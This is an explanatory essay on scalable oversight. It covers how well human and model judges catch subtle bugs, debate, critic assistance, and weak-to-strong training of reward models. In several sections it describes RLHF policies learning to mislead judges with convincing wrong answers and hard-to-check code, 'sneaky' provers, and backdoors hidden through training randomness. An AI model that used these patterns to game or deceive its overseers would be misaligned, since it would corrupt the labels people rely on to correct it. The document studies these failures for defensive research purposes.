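According to research reviewed in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), language models usually verify answers more easily than they generate them. Developers rely on this when they sample many answers and keep the best. But *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that for facts, the advantage is robust only within a certain range of exposure to the fact during training. It also cites an earlier study that found no advantage on one set of factual questions, and another study in which models seemed to generate better than they verified.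 So how much easier it is to judge an answer than to generate one depends on the task and on what the judge already knows.

### Where the advantage disappears

Cryptography depends on tasks where producing is easier than checking. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether a given string of data is an encrypted picture of a dog. Leike lists this as an exception to his principle that checking is easier than producing, along with signatures, which are easier to write than to authenticate.

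Computer code can have the same property. A reviewer may need to understand the whole program to find a flaw hidden in one line. Running the program can often save effort, but not if it might contain malicious code. Leike suggests that in this case rewriting the program from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. He adds that someone can plant a backdoor in an AI model just by controlling the randomness used in its training. A reviewer who had never heard of this trick would miss the backdoor.

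Confirming a flaw is much easier than finding it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike says he would find it much easier to check a bug that another model had pointed out than to discover it himself. A judge without such help has to think of what to check. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* draws a similar distinction between applying a specification, which is judgement, and writing one, which is generation from scratch. The hospital's staff could easily count the allergy lists before and after the migration if someone thought to do it.

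Some consequences only become visible later. A missing allergy list does no harm until a doctor prescribes penicillin to an allergic patient, perhaps years after the judge compared the programs. Leike gives the example of nutritional supplements, which buyers without laboratory equipment can only evaluate by taking them and seeing how they feel, and the market often fills with poor products. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* also focuses on evaluation, and argues that some parts of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others.

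Judges of an essay or a poem may face a different problem, because there may be no correct verdict. When judges disagree about taste, a judge's accuracy can only mean agreement with particular people, and giving the judge more time won't settle whose taste should count.

### Average pairs, hard pairs and pairs after training

A judge can be reliable on most outputs and still be a bad source of labels. Suppose the better program also looks better in 90% of pairs, and the hospital's judge is right about 70% of those. In the other 10%, the worse program has tidier documentation and a hidden fault, and the judge is right about only 20%. The judge is therefore right in 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 20% = 65% of all pairs.

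This judge is better than chance on average but much worse than chance on the pairs where a mistake could harm a patient. Adding judges of the same kind would make this problem worse. If three such judges voted independently, the majority would be right on 78% of the easy pairs but only 10% of the hard ones.

If the hospital trains a policy to produce outputs this judge prefers, the policy will write more tidy programs with hidden faults, because these tend to win their comparisons. If hard pairs grow from 10% to 60% of the total, the judge's accuracy falls from 65% to 40%, even though the judge hasn't changed. Once more than 40% of the pairs are hard, the judge's labels are less accurate than random guesses.

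The reduction therefore needs a judge who is better than chance on average, on the hard pairs that matter, and after training has changed the outputs. Testing the judge on a random sample of pairs before training measures only average accuracy.

### How well people find subtle bugs

In his July 2024 talk, Leike said that people were not yet weak supervisors, because those hired to review replies from ChatGPT or Claude could usually tell whether the replies were good. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), which Leike co-authored and which came out the same month, concluded that typical people could no longer consistently evaluate models' output without help. Both statements can be true if people judge most replies well but do badly on the hard ones.

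McAleese and colleagues studied hard cases by having contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug and were asked to check that an AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors then reviewed the code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the programs, and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

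Even so, the contractors caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained with RLHF to point out problems in code. The team attribute the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with a software library, and to the difficulty of some bugs. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than those who worked alone. They also reported fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT did, though more than contractors who worked alone.

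The inserted bugs favoured CriticGPT, since most of its training data came from the same insertion procedure. On naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human-written ones in 63% of cases. But another contractor had already spotted these bugs, so the test set left out the natural bugs that people miss.

The team ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first labeller had rated flawless. Where it flagged a problem, people re-examined the reply alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, they said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second labeller checked replies rated flawless without seeing critiques, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. The comparison is not quite fair, because only the first group was limited to replies CriticGPT had flagged. It still shows that ordinary labelling misses some serious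 problems.

A better review doesn't necessarily lead to a more accurate verdict. Leike's talk describes a more direct test, in which people decided whether programs written by a model were correct. The researchers knew the answers from test cases, but the judges could not run the code or write tests. Judges with a critic were more accurate on average, but the difference was small enough to be noise. Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'" and said that a critic built on a better model might have a clearer effect.

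### Strong models that argue before a weak judge

An assistant that argues for an answer can also mislead a judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used weaker language models in place of human judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). In debate, two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for opposite answers. In consultancy, one copy argued for an answer and the judge asked it questions. The team took 128 questions from each of nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science.

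On every kind of task, judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultation when the researchers assigned the consultant a wrong answer half the time. Experiments with human judges have had similar results. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that humans made many of their errors in consultations because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

On reading tasks where only the debaters could see the article, most judges did better with debate than with no help, and better still when they read the article themselves. On questions where judges and debaters had the same information, the results were mixed.

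| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No statistically significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters. They conclude that debate had little or no benefit for a judge moderately weaker than the model it supervises.

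The team also looked at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to how a policy normally behaves. Judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong. Suppose a judge accepts the consultant's answer 90% of the time, whether or not it is correct. On the questions without an article, the consultant chose correctly 84% of the time, so this judge would be right 77% of the time overall, but only 10% of the time when the consultant was wrong. A developer who saw only the 77% might think the judge was competent, but the judge's approval would contain no information about correctness, so training a policy on it would not discourage mistakes.

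When a debater had chosen the wrong answer, the opponent's arguments helped judges reject it far more often than they did in consultancy. But judges were also somewhat less likely to accept a right answer. This may be a good tradeoff for producing training labels, since the stronger model most needs correction on the pairs it gets wrong.

None of the models had been trained to win these debates, so the experiment doesn't show how well judges would do against debaters that had been. The debaters had also been trained with RLHF to be honest, among other things, which might have made them worse at defending wrong answers.

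### Judges and a policy trained for approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judged a policy's outputs before and after the policy was trained. The policy answered questions about long stories, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and wrote short programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own test cases. Both groups were paid more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the policy had produced an output.

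For the stories, the team trained one policy against a reward model based on people's verdicts on arguments, and another against a reward model based on ordinary chat preferences. For the programs, the team had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. They had noticed that people usually wrote only two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem.

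| Task and reward | Human error before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, chat preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The judges were better than chance on average in all three settings before the policies were trained, but worse than chance in one of them afterward. They approved the trained policies' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the outputs were hardly more correct. The judges hadn't become careless, since they spent slightly longer on programs and wrote slightly more tests for them than before.

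Many of the incorrect programs passed every test the judges wrote, even though training had used different tests. The programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so judges found them harder to read and relied more on testing. On the stories, trained policies cited invented or selective evidence more convincingly and contradicted themselves less often.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute that ordinary RLHF caused these changes. They found that the code cut the stories, which average about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500. In 86–88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the stories at all. The policy therefore usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise it, but the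 policy could still earn more reward by sounding convincing.

They then repeated the chat-preference experiment with full stories, a newer model and some other changes. The policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of staying flat. When they kept the newer model but cut the policy's stories short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human part of the study. They also didn't retrain the programming policy, although they found that the code had cut off about a third of the programming problems too.

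The human measurements still show that people can become much worse at judging when training changes the outputs. They are weaker evidence about how often this happens when a policy can earn approval by being right. For the hospital, the judge may be able to tell which program is better in some pairs but not in others. Where the judge can recognise a good program, training can reward the policy for writing one, but on the hard pairs the reward depends on how good the programs look, as it did in the flawed experiment.

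Outputs can become harder to judge even when the policy isn't trained to please a judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

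The team's alternative, checkability training, adds a small verifier that learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. In most reported runs, pretraining the verifier took about a thousandth as much compute as pretraining the main model, called the prover. The prover plays two roles.

- *Helpful:* the prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier.
- *Sneaky:* the prover earns reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

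After each round, the team trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions, so it learned from the tricks that had worked before. People's accuracy on the helpful solutions rose over the rounds, and they needed less time. Writing for a limited verifier had made the solutions clearer to people too, even though no person took part in the training.

The prover trained for checkability solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness, a loss the team call a legibility tax. Leike suggested letting a model reason privately first and then write a clear solution, but the team had not tried this. The sneaky solutions also became harder for people to judge as training went on, though this finding comes from a pilot study that the team describe as potentially flawed. Checkability training also needs known answers to decide which solutions are correct, so a developer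 can't use it directly on tasks where nobody knows the answers.

### Correcting the labels before weak-to-strong training

If an unaided judge fails on hard pairs, developers can use assisted comparisons to improve the labels before the strong student is trained on them. Ansh Radhakrishnan proposes a version in which a model criticises both responses and the person records both a preference and a degree of confidence. Developers then train the reward model on the confident comparisons alone, or on all of them with an added loss term that encourages confident predictions.

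Once a critic has pointed out that program B skips the older files, the hospital's judge only has to open one of those files to check. Suppose the critic finds the hidden fault in 60% of the hard pairs, and the judge chooses correctly in 90% of those pairs but still only 20% of the rest. Accuracy on hard pairs then rises from 20% to 62%. If the critic's imaginary bugs lower accuracy on easy pairs from 70% to 68%, overall accuracy rises only from 65% to 67.4%.

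This small increase in the average would be easy to miss, because with 400 verdicts in each condition, chance would typically move each measured accuracy by about 2.4 points. An inconclusive result like Leike's is therefore compatible with either a large benefit on hard pairs or no benefit at all. A better experiment would report accuracy separately for pairs that unaided judges usually get wrong.

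The student would then learn from labels that are no longer wrong on most of the hard pairs. It would still need to generalise beyond the remaining mistakes, but it would start with better labels than the unaided judge could provide.

Assisted judging assumes that the critic can find the flaw and that the judge can check the critic's claim. Writing a good critique is itself a generation task. McAleese and colleagues worked mostly with short pieces of code, and did not test programs spread across several files or bugs whose causes are scattered over many lines. Checking the claim can also be hard. If the judge must understand the whole database to confirm that the older files matter, the critique still leaves the judge with a difficult judgement to make.

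A critic might also detect a flaw and not mention it. The discriminator-critique gap, which Leike discussed in 2022, measures this by comparing the flaws a model can recognise with those it points out. The gap was surprisingly small in OpenAI's early critique experiments, where assistance helped people find 50% more flaws, but the gap didn't shrink as models grew. If the critic and the policy come from the same base model, they may also share blind spots, so the critic misses the mistakes the policy is most likely to make.

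Filtering by confidence works only if judges are less confident when they are wrong. In the story experiment by Wen and colleagues, training the policy led people to accept wrong answers with complete confidence more often. A filter that kept only confident verdicts would not have removed those mistakes.

Assistance must also keep working as the policy changes. A policy trained to win an assisted judge's approval could learn to write programs whose flaws the critic misses. Kirchner and colleagues suggest training critics on subtle flaws generated by their sneaky prover, which might help critics keep up with the policy, at least on tasks with known answers. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics can remove some consistent biases from the labels but introduce others. They write that the ideal test would compare policies trained with and without critic-assisted labels, but they considered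 it too expensive and assumed that labels from people who catch more bugs would produce a better policy.

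## Whether the reward model learns what is better or what the judge would say

Critics can remove some of a judge's mistakes, but the student still trains on labels that contain the rest. Step 3 assumes that the student won't copy them. Nothing in the training objective discourages copying, so any improvement on the judge has to come from something other than the objective.

### The loss rewards imitation

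Suppose the judge gives program A a probability q of being better, and the reward model predicts p. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the loss is lowest when p equals q. If q is 0.7, a prediction of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.61 and a prediction of 0.99 gives a loss of 1.39. A reward model that is almost certain A is better therefore has more than twice the loss of one that matches the judge's probability, even if A is better.

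A student with unlimited data and enough capacity does best on its training objective by reproducing its supervisor's predictions, which gives it the supervisor's accuracy and a performance gap recovered (PGR) of zero. A student can outperform a supervisor whose judgment of each pair is fixed only if something stops it from fitting the supervisor's mistakes, or if pretraining has made the right answers easier to learn than the mistakes. Reward models can't fit some mistakes because they score each output separately. For example, they can't reproduce the preferences of a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

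### Two judges who are right equally often

Two hypothetical judges each pick the better of two answers 70% of the time. The erratic judge is wrong on a random 30% of pairs. The biased judge always picks the more confident-sounding answer, which is the worse one in 30% of pairs.

A student can learn to rank answers by quality or by how confident they sound. The table gives the average loss for each kind of student, assuming the student assigns the best-fitting probability to its choices.

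| Student ranks by | Loss on the erratic judge's labels | Loss on the biased judge's labels | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.61 | 0.61 | 100% |
| Confident tone | 0.68 | 0 | 70% |

With the erratic judge, training favours the student that ranks by quality. That student matches the judge's probabilities exactly, giving the better answer a 70% chance in every pair. It is more accurate than the judge because it always picks the likelier answer, while the judge picks the worse one 30% of the time. The student needs enough labels for the correct verdicts to outnumber the errors. If it pooled the verdicts on just 21 similar pairs, the majority would be right about 97% of the time.

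With the biased judge, training favours the student that ranks by tone, and more labels make that outcome more certain. The developer can't tell the judges apart by their accuracy, and would be misled by comparing their consistency, because the biased judge always gives the same verdict when a pair comes up again, while the erratic judge does so only 58% of the time.

Prior knowledge can delay the student from learning the judge's bias. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated OpenAI's experiments with open models, compares weak-to-strong training to Bayesian inference. The labels favour the supervisor's rules of thumb, but the student starts with a stronger belief in the true answers. Suppose pretraining has made "the judge picks the better answer" a million times more plausible to the student than "the judge picks the more confident answer". Each of the biased judge's labels lowers the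 natural logarithm of these odds by 0.61 on average, so about 23 labels are enough to reverse them.

Real judges rarely follow such a simple rule. If the best available description of a judge's mistakes improved the predictions by only 0.001 per label, reversing the same odds would take about 14,000 labels. Neural networks don't literally calculate like this, but the example fits how OpenAI's larger students first improved and then began to overfit.

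### When disagreement measures improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions a student improves by at least as much as it disagrees with its supervisor. Their theorem concerns models that predict a number, such as an essay's mark. Let D(f, g) be the average squared difference between two sets of predictions. Then

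D(student, truth) ≤ D(supervisor, truth) − D(student, supervisor).

The last term is called the misfit. If the supervisor's error is 1 and the misfit is 0.64, the student's error is at most 0.36. The theorem has three conditions.

- *Convexity:* the average of any two functions the student could learn, whether weighted or not, is also a function it could learn. This holds when training changes only a final linear layer.
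- *Realisability:* the truth is among the functions the student could learn.
- *Exact fitting:* among those functions, the student finds the one closest to the supervisor's predictions over the whole distribution of inputs.

For the proof, expand the supervisor's error:

D(supervisor, truth) = D(student, truth) + D(student, supervisor) + 2E[(truth − student)(student − supervisor)],

where E is the average over inputs. If the final term were negative, moving the student's predictions slightly towards the truth would also bring them closer to the supervisor's. Convexity makes those predictions available to the student, which contradicts the assumption that it had already found the closest ones. The final term is therefore at least zero, and the inequality follows.

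Suppose an essay marker's errors have two unrelated parts. A liking for long essays, which the student can represent, contributes 0.36 to the squared error. A pattern the student can't represent contributes the other 0.64. A student that learns a linear function drops the second part and keeps the first, so its error is 0.36 and it inherits the whole bias towards length. A more expressive student that could represent both parts would have no misfit and no gain. The theorem is therefore consistent with the imitation argument, because the gain comes only from errors the student couldn't copy.

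*Accuracy Is Not Value* extends the analysis to several supervisors. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the largest errors lie within what the student can represent. The student can do worse than its labels because it may also be unable to represent part of the truth. A few reliable labels help a developer choose between supervisors, and the number needed depends on the number of supervisors, not the size of the student's representation.

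Charikar and colleagues tested their theorem on synthetic data, molecular properties, essays by English learners, and French reviews of public services. The gain generally followed the misfit closely, even when they broke the convexity condition on synthetic data. But when the better model supervised the worse one, the misfit measured how much accuracy the student lost, so disagreement with a supervisor is a good sign only if the student is better able to represent the truth.

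### Why the inequality does not cover preferences

Reward models train with cross-entropy rather than squared error. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy, provided the student's functions form a convex set. If they don't, a similar result holds for weighted averages of k models, with an extra error term that vanishes as k grows. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also extends the proof to KL divergence, under the same convexity condition.

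A reward model breaks that condition even if developers train only its last layer. Suppose one reward model gives A a 90% chance of beating B, and B a 90% chance of beating C. Under Bradley–Terry, A then has a 98.8% chance of beating C. A second reward model gives 50% for all three pairs. Averaging the two gives 70%, 70% and 74.4%, but a reward model that gives 70% for the first two pairs must give 84.5% for the third, so no reward model can learn the average.

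Realisability is also doubtful. When annotators disagree, the truth about a pair of outputs is the share of people who prefer each one, and there may be no single set of scores that reproduces those shares.

Even a version of the theorem that covered reward models would bound the error in their probabilities, not the number of pairs they rank correctly. If the supervisor gives the worse program a 90% chance of being better and the student gives it 60%, the student's error is smaller, but both rank the pair wrongly.

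The direction of the disagreement matters as well. Charikar and colleagues point out that in their setting any misfit is "in the correct direction". On a yes-or-no question, the student can disagree with a correct label as easily as with a wrong one:

gain in accuracy = share of mistakes corrected − share of correct labels rejected,

with both shares measured over all pairs. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of pairs, and the student rejects 20% of its mistakes and 5% of its correct labels. The student corrects 6% of all pairs and spoils 3.5%. The two models disagree on 9.5% of pairs, but the student gains only 2.5 points.

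### How closely students imitate small models

A student that was right about everything would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor was right. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than that, so their students were copying some of the supervisors' mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit the labels. The trends were similar on the ChatGPT preference data.

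On preferences, however, the larger students were hardly more accurate. By the formula above, a larger student that rejects more of its supervisor's mistakes but gains almost no accuracy must also reject more of the supervisor's correct labels. A student can therefore imitate its supervisor less without getting better at identifying the better response.

Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least with limited data. They also tried to make these errors harder to fit. Adding random noise to the weak labels made them harder for the student to simulate, especially early in training, but did not improve its final performance. Stronger weight decay, dropout and restricted parameter updates did not significantly improve performance either. The team did not tune these methods fully, but the results are evidence against Radhakrishnan's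 hope that added noise will stop a student from simulating its teachers. One likely reason the noise did not help is that it obscures the correct labels as well as the pattern in the mistakes.

EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise Llama 3 with 8 billion. PGR was positive on all 21 language datasets where the models left room for improvement. The team then tried several ways to rely more on the student's prior knowledge.

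- *Relabelling:* a trained student labelled its own training data again, and a fresh copy learned from the new labels. Two rounds brought no consistent improvement.
- *Simple classifiers on the student's activations:* the team used these to make predictions directly, to replace the weak labels, or to discard labels they strongly disagreed with. All three generally did worse than plain training.
- *The confidence loss:* this beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135).

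Relying on the student alone is also risky. EleutherAI note that after many rounds of relabelling, the student might settle on whatever function comes most naturally to it, even one unrelated to the task. They conclude that developers need a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision to check which way a student has generalised.

A student model that gives its supervisor's answers may still represent better ones internally. On a subset of the language benchmarks, Burns and colleagues used true labels to train linear classifiers on students' activations. These classifiers averaged 72% accuracy on the original pretrained models and 78% on models already trained on weak labels. Full training on true labels averaged 82%, while the weakly trained students' own outputs scored well below 78%. Training on a flawed judge's labels had made the correct answers easier to extract from the activations,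 but extracting them still required true labels.

### Different mistakes at the same error rate

For their science questions, Burns and colleagues built random errors, which correspond to the erratic judge, and perfectly reproducible errors, which correspond to the biased one. They also combined the two. They took a supervisor that used only 300 of the student's features, so that the student could copy it exactly, and flipped some of its labels at random. A student trained on these labels recovered roughly the accuracy that the supervisor had before the flips, so it removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

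They then compared six sets of labels with the same error rate on the language benchmarks. One set came from an ordinary weak supervisor. In the others, the wrong labels fell on random examples, the longest examples, the shortest examples, those where the strong ceiling was least confident, or those where it was most confidently correct. PGR varied greatly between the sets. With random errors, it often improved throughout training.

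In the most extreme test, the prompt included the weak supervisor's answer. Each question ended with text such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?", where the word "correct" or "incorrect" came from the weak supervisor. The student could then fit the labels just by repeating that word.

| Training | Average PGR on the original tasks | Average PGR with the weak label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
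| Plain | About 0.2 | 0.002 |
| With the confidence loss | About 0.8 | 0.046 |

The students started from the same pretrained models and learned from the same labels. Making the supervisor easy to predict was enough to remove nearly all the gain. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but the average of 0.046 has an uncertainty of 0.108, so it is hard to distinguish from zero.

The test matters because a sufficiently capable student might be able to infer the judge's verdict, even though no developer would write it into a reward model's input.

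### Why human judges may be easier to copy

Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, and much of that text consists of people's judgements, such as reviews, marked essays, forum arguments and comments on code. To predict this text well, a model has to represent what impresses people, including when they are wrong to be impressed. When developers train the model on a human judge's labels, "what a reviewer would say" may therefore be as easy to learn as "which program is better", and where the two differ, the labels match what the reviewer would say.

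OpenAI's student models had no comparable preparation for copying small models and had to infer those models' mistakes from the weak labels alone. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may therefore be too optimistic. This warning applies equally to later work on preferences, such as that of Le and colleagues, where the supervisors were also language models.

Human judges may be harder to copy than this suggests. Many of their mistakes come from tiredness or haste, which the student can't detect from the text of two programs, so those mistakes look random to it. Judges also have different biases. If one likes long answers and another likes short ones, their biases partly cancel when their labels are pooled, provided the student can't tell who supplied each label. But pooling doesn't remove biases that most judges share, and these are also the biases with the most examples in human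 writing.

A model can be pretrained without learning about its judge. In an image experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise DINO, a model that had learned from pictures without any labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time, DINO 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%, which gives a PGR of 41.5%. But language models learn about programs and reviewers from the same text, so developers can't easily give them one kind of knowledge without the other.

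### Mistakes that the judge and the student share

A student can also repeat a judge's mistake because it would have made the same mistake itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much this matters. Their measure of similarity is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would show. Two models that each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly would agree on 58% by chance. If they agree on 79%, κ is 0.21/0.42, or 0.5. The full version uses the models' probabilities and, on multiple-choice questions, distinguishes between different wrong answers.

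The team paired four weak models with three strong ones and trained the students on 15 of OpenAI's language tasks, using the confidence loss. The more similar the supervisor and the untrained student were, the less the student gained from training (a correlation of −0.85). Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy between the two models. Controlling for those differences weakened it to −0.35, which was still statistically significant. The study doesn't establish that similarity causes the smaller gains.

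It also shows that copying the supervisor can be useful. On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the strong ceiling got right, the students were right 71.9% of the time. On questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling got wrong, they were still right 42.2% of the time, presumably because they had learned something from the supervisor that the ceiling had not learned from true labels. A good student therefore has to adopt some of the supervisor's judgments and reject others, and the loss doesn't indicate which.

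*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) includes a deliberately harsh test of shared mistakes in reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. For varying shares of the training problems, it replaced the correct answer with the most common wrong one among 96 answers sampled from the model before training. Llama models earned high rewards but generalised less well, which suggests that they learned the wrong answers. Qwen models generalised even when almost all the labels were corrupted. They can't have learned which answers were right from labels that were nearly all wrong, so improvement under a bad judge is not in itself evidence that a model has learned what the judge's labels were meant to teach.

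Shared mistakes may become more common. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. This matters most if developers replace human judges with models. Model judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

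There is less evidence on whether models make the same mistakes as people. Goel and colleagues cite earlier research in which image classifiers trained on more data made mistakes more like those of humans. They also note that human annotators sometimes show the same biases as model judges, such as favouring long answers. Neither finding shows how often a strong student and a human reviewer would both misjudge the same pair of long programs.

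Developers can look for both problems using pairs in which a suspected bias favors the worse answer. A student that had learned the biased judge's rule would be right on 70% of ordinary pairs, but on none of the pairs where the worse answer sounded more confident. Leike's method of planting flaws can produce such pairs. The hospital could take a short script that it knows works, break it, and give the broken version better documentation. If the pretrained model prefers the working script when prompted but the trained reward model prefers the broken one, training has taught the reward model the judge's mistake. If both prefer the broken one, the pretrained model probably already shared the mistake. The hospital can only test for biases that somebody there has thought of.
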